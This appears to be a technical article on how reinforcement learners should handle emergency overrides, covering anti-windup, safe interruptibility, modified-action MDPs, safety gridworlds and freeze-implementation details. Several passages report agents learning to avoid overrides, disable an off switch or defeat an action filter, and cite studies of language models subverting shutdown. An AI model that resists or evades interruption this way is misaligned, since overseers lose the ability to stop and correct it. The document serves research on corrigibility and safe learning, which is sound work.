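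Recording the executed action removes the false values but leaves the critic with no data on the rejected accelerations. A neural network critic estimates their values by extrapolating from other actions. If it overestimates one, the policy moves towards that acceleration, the monitor rejects it again, and no record ever corrects the estimate.

### Integrator windup

Control engineers have long dealt with a related problem in controllers that do not learn. Many controllers add up the error over time with an integrator and use the total in their commands. This lets a rover hold its speed on a slope, where a fixed command would leave it slightly slow.

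Windup is a mismatch between a controller's output and its internal state (Sarhadi, 2026, *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*). A saturated actuator usually causes it, but an override has the same effect.

Suppose the rover's speed controller aims for 2 metres per second, and the emergency controller holds the rover still for 10 seconds. The error is 2 throughout. With a gain of 0.5, the integrator stores a command of

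$$0.5 \times 2 \times 10 = 10 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

If the motors can deliver only 1, the rover sets off at full power when control is handed back. The stored total starts to fall only once the rover exceeds its target speed. If the controller had no other term, the rover would pass 8 metres per second before the command returned to the motors' range. Practical controllers also respond to the current error, which reduces the overshoot, but the stored command still pushes the wrong way.

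This stored total is experience that changes later behaviour, so it counts as an update. A freeze that covers only neural-network weights would let it keep growing.

*Conditional integration* stops the sum while the controller's command isn't reaching the wheels. The integrator then resumes at hand-back from its value at takeover. Sarhadi also describes a fixed cap on the integrator, often at 50 to 80% of what the actuator can deliver, and a method called back-calculation. The latter leaves the integrator running and subtracts a multiple of the difference between the computed command $u$ and the delivered one:

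$$\dot{I} = e - K\,(u - u_{\text{delivered}}).$$

If $K = 4$ and the delivered command is zero while the rover stands still, the stored command settles at 0.5 instead of climbing to 10. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) use a similar repair, in which the controller calculates its next command from the inputs the machine actually received, which corresponds to recording the executed action.

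For controllers that do adapt their parameters, Landau and colleagues add a switch $\alpha$ to the learning rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t \times \text{correction}, \qquad \alpha_t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Supervised adaptive controllers, such as those Hägglund and Åström describe, stop adapting when their signals are uninformative, as they would be while a rover stands still. Many adaptive controllers gradually discount old data to follow changes in the machine. If each step keeps 98% of the previous weight, 100 steps at a standstill reduce the influence of earlier driving to 13%. Suspending adaptation preserves what the controller learned while the rover was moving.

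The threshold for this switch is hard to set. If it is too low, the parameters can drift under a constant disturbance, and if it is too high, adaptation stays off and the parameters remain wrong. Landau and colleagues give no general value because the right one depends on the application.

### From substituted actions to smooth blending

In 2019, Phan and colleagues used an inverted pendulum to compare policies trained on substituted actions with policies trained on penalised proposals. They trained each policy for a million steps, then ran it from the same 1,000 random states. Each run ended at the first unrecoverable action or after 500 steps.

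The policies trained on substituted actions made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the policies trained with penalised proposals made none. The result was the same for TRPO, an on-policy method, and DDPG, an off-policy one. It also held when random safe actions replaced the emergency controller's, so the particular braking rule did not cause the failures.

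DDPG failed even though an off-policy learner can use such data. Its records were accurate, but none showed what follows an unrecoverable action, and no penalty discouraged the policy from proposing one. The test was also harsh because it removed the emergency controller that had been present throughout training. With the controller in place, the same policies would have been safe but would have triggered it constantly.

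In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (June 2026), Cao, Zhao and colleagues examined what happens to the critic during training. They compared a hard override with their own method, AutoSafe, which fades the safe controller in gradually. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy method.

In the most direct test, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a target position. The safe controller always steered towards the centre of the track. The target was either at the centre or 0.1 or 0.2 metres from it, and the farther away it was, the more the safe controller and the learning policy worked against each other. Under the hard override, interventions became less frequent at first, but with the two off-centre targets their frequency levelled off after about 20,000 steps (less than seven minutes at 50 steps a second), just as the critic's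 error rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the safe controller's share of the action kept falling.

Cao and colleagues attribute the plateau to extrapolation errors in the critic, aliasing, and sudden jumps between two controllers' data, but the experiment does not separate these causes. The task's reward also included no penalty for rejected proposals. Such penalties were associated with success on the pendulum, so they might have ended the plateau without any blending.

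AutoSafe executes a mixture of the policy's action and the safe one:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{task} + \lambda\,a_{safe}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the safety margin, which runs from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge. The learner adjusts $p$, which sets how late the safe controller takes effect. With half the margin left, the safe controller's share of the mixture is 38% at $p=1$ and 8% at $p=5$. Because the mixture changes smoothly with the policy's action, the critic's gradient still reaches the policy during a partial intervention. The variance of the policy's actions also shrinks near the edge, because it is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^2$.

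The main experiment covered four simulated tasks: balancing the pole, dosing insulin, flying a quadrotor to a target, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The baselines were plain SAC, the hard override, a filter that replaces each action with the nearest safe one, two other ways of combining a safe controller with a learned one, and two methods that train the policy to respect limits without overriding it. The table gives average returns over five training runs, with safety violations in brackets.

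| Task | Plain SAC | Hard override | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 (74.4) | 384.5 (0) | 477.7 (0) |
| Insulin | −155.0 (24.4) | −124.0 (0) | −131.2 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 (2,437) | 17.5 (50) | 740.8 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 (1,896) | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 2,015.2 (0) |

AutoSafe was the only method with no violations in any task, but its large advantage over the hard override comes from the quadrotor. The override did slightly better on insulin, and the difference on the four-legged robot is small compared with the variation between runs. The results therefore show that a hard override can ruin learning in a difficult task, but not that it usually does.

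In three further runs on a physical cart-pole, the system learned safely while the safe controller's share declined. A small onboard computer ran the policy, and a remote workstation updated its weights.

Blending still becomes a hard override at the edge of the safe region, where $\lambda$ reaches 1 and the policy's action no longer affects the result. AutoSafe reduces how often the system reaches that edge but does not help the policy learn from the steps taken there. It also needs a safe controller that gives a sensible action in every state, and a model of the machine to build that controller from. Cao and colleagues note that an inaccurate or overcautious model can restrict exploration, and that the safe region may have to change during operation if obstacles move.

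### Learners that can continue

DDPG and SAC are both off-policy, so using an off-policy method doesn't by itself remove the need for a freeze. The learner also has to treat the executed action correctly throughout its calculation.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a SAC learner that does this. Its replay buffer stores both actions, and the critic trains on the executed one. The same care goes into the target, where the learner takes the policy's next proposal, passes it through the safety filter, and uses the filtered action as $a'$:

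$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \phi(s', a')).$$

SAC's usual bonus for varied behaviour is left out here. If the target used the policy's proposed action instead of the filtered one, it could include the critic's value estimate for an action the filter would never allow. A separate penalty encourages the policy to propose actions that need no filtering.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the policy to imitate the executed safe actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. It avoids the extrapolation problem because the learner never searches the critic for the best action among all possible proposals. However, the policy can only learn to choose among the kinds of action already in its data.

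In the simplest setting, the proposed action can be the right one to record. Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and proposal still converges if the safety filter counts as part of the environment, according to *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024). Aliasing does no lasting damage there, because entries with equal values are correct and no network has to extrapolate between them. Outside that setting, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that replacing unsafe actions with the nearest safe one generally disrupts Q-learning, although a simple alternative solves the problem. Policy-gradient methods also need corrections to remain unbiased.

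Some robot-learning systems keep training during interventions. In the method that *BEE* (2026) builds on, a human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong. The replay buffer stores the operator's action as the executed action, a second buffer keeps a copy as a demonstration, and off-policy updates continue between short sequences of actions. Freezing updates would protect little in such a system and would delay learning from the corrections.

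## How a learning policy comes to avoid or ignore overrides

Overrides can also change the routes a policy chooses. If a rover receives less reward on streets where the emergency controller often takes over, its policy may learn to avoid those streets, even if the designer wants deliveries there.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

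The designer's reward function was correct, but the learner treated the rescues as part of the task. Staying indoors does little harm, but the same reward calculation also favours anything else that prevents a shutdown, such as disabling the stop button.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe overrides with an *interruption scheme* that has three parts, $\langle I, \theta, \pi^{INT} \rangle$. The function $I(h)$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines whether to interrupt after the history $h$, which is the monitor's job. The policy $\pi^{INT}$ acts during the interruption, like the emergency controller. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that an interruption takes effect when the monitor calls for one at time $t$. The system then executes action $a$ with probability

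$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a|h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a|h).$$

The designer sets $\theta$, the probability that the system obeys the stop button when someone presses it. At $\theta = 0.9$, the system ignores about one press in ten, which is odd for a stop button but necessary for the proofs.

A policy $\pi$ is *safely interruptible* if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{INT}$, some sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 gives

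$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \big] = 0.$$

$h_t$ is the history the interrupted system has produced. $V^*$ is the return the best policy would earn from that point if no further override occurred, and $V^\pi$ is the task policy's return under the same assumption. Overrides may slow learning but must not permanently bias it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes this requirement as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim that a system should help its operators correct it instead of resisting them.

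### When avoiding overrides pays

Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states to show that the policy with the highest reward can fail to meet this definition. The states could be a quiet street and a busy one. On the quiet street, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to the busy street, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and keeps the rover there. On the busy street, $a$ again gives 1, but an override forces $b$, which gives nothing on that street. The discount factor is 0.5.

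Without overrides, always choosing $a$ earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. Now suppose overrides take effect at least half the time on the busy street. The first reward is still 1, but the next averages 0.5 at most. Even if every later reward were 1, the total could not exceed

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + \dots) = 1.75.$$

A policy that always chooses $b$ never enters the busy street, so no override ever affects it. It earns $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$.

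While the overrides continue, avoidance is therefore the better policy. If they stopped, the best policy would earn 2 and the avoiding policy would still earn 1.8. This gap is permanent, so the avoiding policy is not safely interruptible. If overrides succeed with probability $\theta$, the bound is $2 - 0.5\theta$, which is below 1.8 whenever $\theta$ exceeds 0.4.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and a one-line repair

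Whether a learner ends up avoiding the busy street depends on which next action $a'$ it uses in its target. Q-learning, an off-policy method, uses the action with the highest estimated value. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the action that the system executed next.

Q-learning's estimates for $a$ converge to 2 on both streets. An override on the busy street produces an accurate record of $b$, worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The best action there is still worth 2, so on the quiet street the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for $a$ and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for $b$. The policy chooses $a$, as it would have without overrides.

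In Sarsa's target, the forced action takes the place of $a'$. If overrides succeed half the time, the value of $a$ on the quiet street is at most

$$1 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1) = 1.75,$$

and the policy settles on $b$, which is worth 1.8. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the limit for $a$ falls to 1.5, so the bias gets worse.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing one line. *Safe Sarsa* draws $a'$ from the task policy, whatever the system executes:

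$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1}, a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s_{t+1}).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each change. With this rule, the estimates converge to the same values for every $\theta$. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions.

Both methods must still store the executed action as $a_t$. If they stored the proposed action instead, the estimate for proposing $a$ on the busy street would include the zero rewards from the forced $b$. Even with Q-learning, the value of $a$ on the quiet street would then be at most 1.75, and the policy would avoid the busy street.

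Switching the learner off during the override doesn't necessarily help. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if this also ends the training run, the run still collects less reward. In the street example, ending the run on arrival in the busy street gives $a$ a target of 1, compared with 1.8 for $b$. The paper instead proposes moving the learner into a simulation during the override, where it continues to collect simulated rewards. Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting the interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias.

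### An override that has to work every time

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that there are finitely many states, that the system can reach each state from every other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. A real rover meets none of these conditions. Its position and speed vary continuously, it cannot undo a collision, and trying every action would include accelerating towards pedestrians. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result, which holds on average over time, to a much larger class of environments, but their proof uses an ideal learner that no computer could run.

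The system must keep exploring forever, which is also why $\theta$ has to stay below 1. If an override always worked in some state, the system would never execute any other action there. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules is $\theta = 1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts the visits to the state. With $c = 1$, the system ignores 10% of overrides at the hundredth visit and 1% at the ten-thousandth. If the monitor called for an override at every visit, the system would ignore almost 200 of the first 10,000. Another schedule is $\theta = 1 - c/\log t$, where $t$ is the total number of steps. With $c = 1$, a rover that acts ten times a second would still ignore about 5% of overrides after a year of continuous driving.

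Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta$, the probability that an interruption takes effect, could rise faster. But an emergency brake that sometimes fails to engage would be unacceptable, so an emergency override needs $\theta = 1$ from the first day, and the guarantee no longer applies in that case.

Q-learning can go wrong in the street example. If the override always works on the busy street, the system never executes $a$ there, so Q-learning never changes its initial estimate for that action. Whether the policy learns to avoid the override then depends on that arbitrary estimate. If it is 0, the best known action on the busy street is the forced $b$, worth at most 0.9, so $a$ on the quiet street is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Q-learning therefore settles on $b$ and avoids the override, just as Sarsa does. If the initial estimate is 10, $a$ on the quiet street is worth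 6, and the policy keeps choosing it and being overridden.

Training before deployment can fix this. If the learner has already found the correct value of 2 for $a$ in a simulator, later overrides don't change it, because they update only the estimate for $b$. This holds when the estimates are separate entries in a table. In a neural network, both estimates depend on the same weights, so an update for $b$ can also shift the estimate for $a$.

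A policy that has finished learning does not have this problem. Orseau and Armstrong show that the optimal policy remains safely interruptible under any interruption scheme, because overrides do not change it. Their theorem matters for policies that are still learning. For emergency overrides, it gives a good rule for choosing $a'$ but no guarantee.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put overrides into a more general model. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the system executes whatever action the policy selects. A *modified-action* Markov decision process adds a function

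$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the system executes $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. Without modification this is simply $\pi(a|s)$. The function can describe an emergency controller, a list of forbidden actions or a damaged motor. It can even depend on the policy as a whole, as when a supervisor tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act.

In the standard model, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that they no longer all lead to the same policy once something modifies the actions. Q-learning's objective does not include $P_A$, so its solution is the best policy for a world without modifications. The same is true of what they call Virtual Sarsa, which, like Safe Sarsa, draws $a'$ from the policy. Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action, accounts for future modifications but ignores any modification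 of the current action, and its equations sometimes have no solution.

An objective that simply maximises total reward accounts for every modification. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can then gain. It can steer towards states where modifications are rarer, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch, or it can choose actions that do not trigger a modification. Empirical Sarsa creates an incentive only for steering towards such states.

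### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes two small tasks that show both sides of this. In each, a robot moves around a grid, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 at the goal.

In the off-switch task, the way to the goal passes through a corridor where the robot has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. A stopped run lasts the full 100 steps and ends at −100, so the direct route averages less than −25. A short detour takes the robot over a button that disables the off switch, so it is certain to reach the goal. The robot earns more reward on average by pressing the button, but the designer wants the robot to ignore it.

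In the whisky task, a bottle stands between the robot and the goal. Drinking it earns 5 points, but the robot then moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal. The random moves represent damage, which the designer wants the robot to avoid.

Langlois and Everitt trained tabular learners on slightly altered versions of both tasks.

| Learner | Next action $a'$ in the target | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
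|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best action | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | policy's own action | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | executed action | yes | no |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore modified actions, so they correctly leave the off switch alone but wrongly drink the whisky. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they collect. They adapted to the modifications in both tasks, so they correctly avoided the whisky but wrongly interfered with the off switch. In another task, they behaved well only where a supervisor was checking.

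Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns on-policy and still ignores the off switch. This evidence is a little weaker than it appears in the table, because late in training some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between using the button and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt attribute the alternation to a fixed learning rate.

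Leike and colleagues also tested neural networks. Rainbow, an off-policy method, ignored the off switch, while A2C, an on-policy method, learned to disable it. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version trained with Sarsa's target avoided it. These results fit the theory, although the grids were tiny and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the training runs.

Rainbow's result also depended on two details of the code. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also switched off *multi-step returns*, a common way to speed up learning in which the target sums the actual rewards of several steps before using an estimate. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky because the target directly included the poor rewards from the random moves. During an emergency override, a three-step target would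 likewise include rewards that the emergency controller collected. A designer who relies on an off-policy learner to ignore overrides therefore has to check this setting.

### Choosing what the learner should ignore

A delivery rover needs to learn to protect its steering without learning to resist its emergency brake. A learner that ignores modified actions won't resist the brake, but it won't learn to protect the steering either. If the rover damages its steering on a high kerb, the learner will go on valuing the kerb as if the rover could still steer perfectly afterwards.

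Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can treat an emergency override and a steering fault differently by choosing which action to record. When the emergency controller brakes, the record should contain the braking. When the policy commands a left turn but the damaged steering keeps the car going straight, the record should contain the left turn. Q-learning then treats the failure to turn as part of the environment and can learn that hitting a kerb reduces reward. This works only for modifications that depend on the policy's choice in the current state, so the record can't represent the effect of a supervisor who tests the whole policy beforehand.

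A learner that ignores overrides also never learns about the accidents they prevent. The common remedy is to penalize each rejected proposal, but then overrides reduce the learner's reward again.

How much this matters depends on what else the policy can do. Suppose the penalty lowers the value of accelerating near a pedestrian to −60, while braking there is worth 6. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so this state is still worth 6. The rover learns to brake in time, and the penalty gives it no reason to avoid the street. If the override comes whatever the policy proposes, as in the rain outside the warehouse, the penalty applies to every action and the policy learns to avoid the place altogether.

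The policy may also learn to bypass the monitor. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges. This makes tampering harder, but the warehouse robot avoided overrides without touching its off switch. To detect such avoidance, operators have to compare the places a policy visits with the places it is supposed to serve.

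### Evidence from deep and large-scale learners

Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests these predictions in deep networks. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It extends the modified-action model to a simulated drone with incomplete information about nearby traffic, and sets $\theta$ to 1, so every override takes effect. The drone learns with PPO, an on-policy actor-critic method. As in Daneshmand and colleagues' method, the reward-based part of the policy's update leaves out the overridden steps but keeps their rewards.

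In principle, this leaves the policy with an incentive to avoid any override that reduces its reward. But the experiment could not reveal such avoidance, because the training program set the start and length of each override at random, so nothing the drone did could make an override less likely. Conrad and colleagues were studying how well the policy flies after it regains control. In their review of the field, they note that research on safe interruptibility has concentrated on training and left out interruptions in deployment.

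A direct test would give a deep learner two routes, one with frequent overrides and one without, and would change only the action $a'$ in the target. It should also keep $\theta$ at 1 and vary how much the learner has learned about the overridden states beforehand, since the street example suggests that this earlier learning can reverse the result.

Far more work has been done on whether language models resist being shut down, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists nine such evaluations from 2024 to 2026. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several of thirteen models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used a similar set-up and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.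 Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single task in which resistance caused no significant harm.

These experiments test how a trained model responds to a shutdown. They do not update the model on data from overrides, so they cannot show which learning rules lead to avoidance. A model might resist shutdown because of its instructions or earlier training, even if its learning rule would ignore every override.

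Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts. They reward an agent for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs, and for pursuing its goal well whichever length it gets. A neutral agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown. This method makes neutrality part of the training objective, whereas safe interruptibility relies on a learning rule that leaves overrides out.

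According to an October 2026 summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the neutrality carried over to situations the agents had not met in training. The agents also scored higher on usefulness than agents with ordinary training, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. Thorstad argues that remedies for the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Both claims can be true, because the usefulness score measures how well an agent does given the length of its run and does not count what it loses by sometimes choosing a short run. A delivery rover's loss would be substantial, since it would abandon some deliveries it could have completed.

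## Putting the freeze into the learning code

To stop updates during an override, a programmer has to do more than switch off the training function, because in common software libraries other parts of the policy keep changing after that. The programmer also has to decide what to do with the records from the emergency and with the last record before it.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below gives the order of operations on the delivery rover, with the learner as a separate program.

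```
every time step, on the rover:
    proposed = task_policy(state)
    who, reason = monitor(state, proposed)
    executed = emergency(state) if who == EMERGENCY else proposed
    send(executed)                   # brake first, do the bookkeeping after

    if who == EMERGENCY and not frozen:
        frozen = True
        update_queue.hold()
        checkpoints.protect(latest one saved before the first warning)

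    reward, next_state = result()
    record = (state, proposed, executed, who, reason, reward, next_state)
    add record to override_data if frozen, otherwise to training_data

learner:
    if not frozen: compute an update from training_data
    if not frozen: install it
```

The braking command goes out first because it is urgent, whereas the freeze can wait a second.

Every record identifies the controller that acted and contains both the proposed and the executed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, lists four ways to train on a replaced action. The learner can use the proposed action with the reward that followed, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action with its reward, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action as separate records. A log with both actions supports all four. In the experiments for *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric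 Safety Proofs* (2025), the buffer received only the proposed action when a fallback had replaced it, so the executed action can't be recovered from that buffer later.

A penalty must be recorded with the proposal that caused it. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a learner that keeps changing the configuration of an industrial control network to frustrate attackers, with a shield that blocks unsafe changes. If the record paired the penalty with the fallback action, it would train the learner to treat the safe default as bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on the executed action, which is compatible with this as long as that action is paired with the reward it actually earned. *BALLAST* also has a check that can fail regardless of what the learner proposes. When that happens, the system alerts an operator and stores nothing, because a penalty would only add noise. The rover's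 record therefore includes the reason for the takeover.

The learner checks the `frozen` flag before it computes an update and again before it installs the result. Suppose a server needs two seconds to compute an update and the takeover comes one second in. The first check has already passed, so only the second keeps the new weights off the rover. An update computed from normal driving may be sound, and the queue can hold it until hand-back, but the queue should cancel any update whose batch contains override records or readings from a sensor that has since failed. If the learner is already writing new weights into the network, it has to finish or undo the whole change, because training never produced a policy that mixes old and new layers.

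An on-policy learner will usually have a partly filled batch at takeover. The learner in *BALLAST* updates after every 2,048 stored steps, which would be almost three and a half minutes of driving on the rover. The batch stays usable because the policy that collected it resumes at hand-back, unless an operator has restored an older version in the meantime.

The system must save checkpoints regularly during normal driving so that it has one from before any danger arose. The newest checkpoint may be too recent. If an hour of bad updates led to the takeover, a checkpoint from five minutes before it contains most of them. The code therefore protects the last checkpoint saved before the first warning, such as a rise in the number of overrides.

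The checkpoint must also be complete. RLlib, the Ray project's reinforcement-learning library, leaves the replay buffer out of its DQN checkpoints by default. Stable-Baselines3, another widely used library, can save the running averages used to scale the inputs, but the programmer has to remember to do so. Restoring the old weights while keeping the new averages produces a policy that has never been used to drive the rover.

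Some records should be deleted because they are false. *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained for 21 hours on a real motor-driven pendulum, including 12 hours overnight with no operator present. If the pendulum swung more than 0.25 radians from the centre, a fixed current pushed it back. At 0.35 radians the low-level controller cut all motor commands, which also stopped the learning. The gap between the limits kept ordinary exploration from ending the run. Neither limit would help if the position sensor slipped, because the controller would measure both from the wrong place and the policy would learn from wrong positions. If that happens, the paper recommends switching off the power and recalibrating the sensor before enabling learning again.

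### What else changes while the weights are fixed

The policy's weights are only part of what experience changes. The table gives a default treatment for the rest.

| State | During the freeze | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser averages | Hold | One more step would move the weights |
| Target network | Hold | It would catch up with the critic |
| Input and reward statistics | Hold | They change what the network receives |
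| Exploration and learning-rate schedules | Hold | They should count only the policy's own steps |
| Recurrent state | Keep running; reset after a sensor fault | It describes the present surroundings |
| Replay buffer | Hold; store override records elsewhere | New records push out old ones |

An optimiser turns gradients into changes of the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight according to a running average of recent gradients, so a weight can keep moving after its gradient becomes zero. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* gives an example with a very large learning rate, in which a weight with its training flag switched off moves from −2.61 to −3.19 on a gradient of zero. With Adam's usual settings, a weight that has been moving steadily in one direction would drift the equivalent of about nine more steps.

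Multiplying the loss by zero during an override does not freeze the policy. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimisers still take a step when the gradient is zero and skip it only when there is no gradient. The safest way to freeze the policy is therefore not to call the optimiser during the override.

A *target network* is a delayed copy of the critic. It supplies the next-state value in the learning target, so that the target does not shift with every update. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn* implements DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. In that code, one function trains the critic and another refreshes the copy. The second function runs after every step in the environment, so the copying continues if a programmer stops only the training and the rover keeps collecting data through the same loop.

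By default, this library copies the whole critic every 10,000 steps, or about every 17 minutes on the rover. If the designer instead moves the copy 1% of the way toward the critic at each step, 95% of the difference between them disappears within 30 seconds, and any fault that entered the critic just before takeover is then in the copy as well.

The same function lowers the exploration rate, the share of actions that the learner picks at random. If the schedule lowers this rate from 1 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps, a ten-minute override that takes 6,000 steps lowers it by almost 0.06, even though the policy took no actions in that time. The learning rate can depend on the same measure of progress. The step counter used for both rates should therefore stop whenever the emergency controller is in control.

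Normalisation statistics can change a policy's behaviour without touching its weights. Suppose the rover has driven for ten minutes at an average of 1.5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an override then holds it still for another ten. If the statistics keep running, the mean falls to 0.75 and the standard deviation rises to 0.83. At 2 metres per second the network used to receive an input of

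$$\frac{2 - 1.5}{0.5} = 1, \quad \text{and now receives} \quad \frac{2 - 0.75}{0.83} = 1.5.$$

Before the override, an input of 1.5 meant 2.25 metres per second, so the policy responds as if the rover were going faster than it is. The effect would be smaller if the rover had a longer driving history. In Gymnasium, a standard library for reinforcement-learning environments, the wrappers that normalize observations and rewards each have a switch that freezes their statistics, but both keep updating them by default.

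Networks with batch normalisation keep similar averages inside their layers, and in training mode the averages can change whenever the network computes an action. A policy in shadow mode should therefore run in evaluation mode.

A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one step to the next, for example to track a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van. This state should keep updating from live sensor readings, because a state held since takeover would describe a scene that no longer exists. If the policy takes its previous action as an input, that input should be the action that was executed.

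A replay buffer has a fixed size. Override data would fill a buffer with room for 300,000 records in a little over eight hours, so a rover held at the kerb overnight would lose all its stored driving experience. A language-model agent's saved notes need similar protection.

### The last transition before takeover

The final record in the training data starts in a state where the task policy acted and ends in one where the emergency controller takes charge. Suppose the policy earned a reward of 1 on this step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic values the next state at 10. The target depends on how the learner interprets the takeover:

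| Interpretation | Learning target |
|---|---|
| The episode was cut short | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| The episode ended | 1 |
| A penalty replaces the result | −20 |

Learning software calls the first two cases *termination* and *truncation*. In termination, the task is over and no more rewards can follow. In truncation, the task could have continued but something outside it stopped the recording. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car race. If the race terminates after the last lap, a car that would crash just past the finishing line loses nothing. If the last lap is only a truncation, the policy learns to drive as though the race continued. The DQN code of Stable-Baselines3 multiplies the next-state value by one minus a flag called `dones`, so the flag's value, 0 or 1, determines whether the target is 10 or 1.

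**Cut short.** This treatment teaches the policy that the takeover makes no difference. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for time limits and for any other interruption that does not come from the environment. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and with this target it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The treatment suits a false alarm or an operator's pause. But if the rover was accelerating towards a pedestrian, a target of 10 teaches the policy that accelerating was a good choice. The value of 10 may also be wrong, because the critic has had little training on states where the policy never gets to act.

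The value must also belong to the correct state. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of GPU routines for reinforcement learning, warns that after a truncation the next value in the buffer belongs to the next episode. On the rover, the next entry in the training data may come from after hand-back, minutes later and on another street. If that state has a value of 3, the target is 3.7 instead of 10. The record should therefore contain its own next state.

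**Ended.** A target of 1 teaches the policy that nothing of value follows a takeover. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a policy for a simulated lunar lander and marked each emergency stop as a termination, with no penalty. The policy still learned to avoid the stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The researchers therefore treat stops as truncations.

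The effect reverses when expected future rewards are negative. If this step earns 1 and the next state is worth −10, the cut-short target is −8, while the target for an ended episode is 1. Using the ended-episode target would then teach the policy to seek overrides, a possibility that Orseau and Armstrong also mention. *ROSARL* (2023) analyses a similar task, in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching an unsafe final state stops these negative rewards. The penalty needed to keep the policy away from that state depends on how long the task can take.

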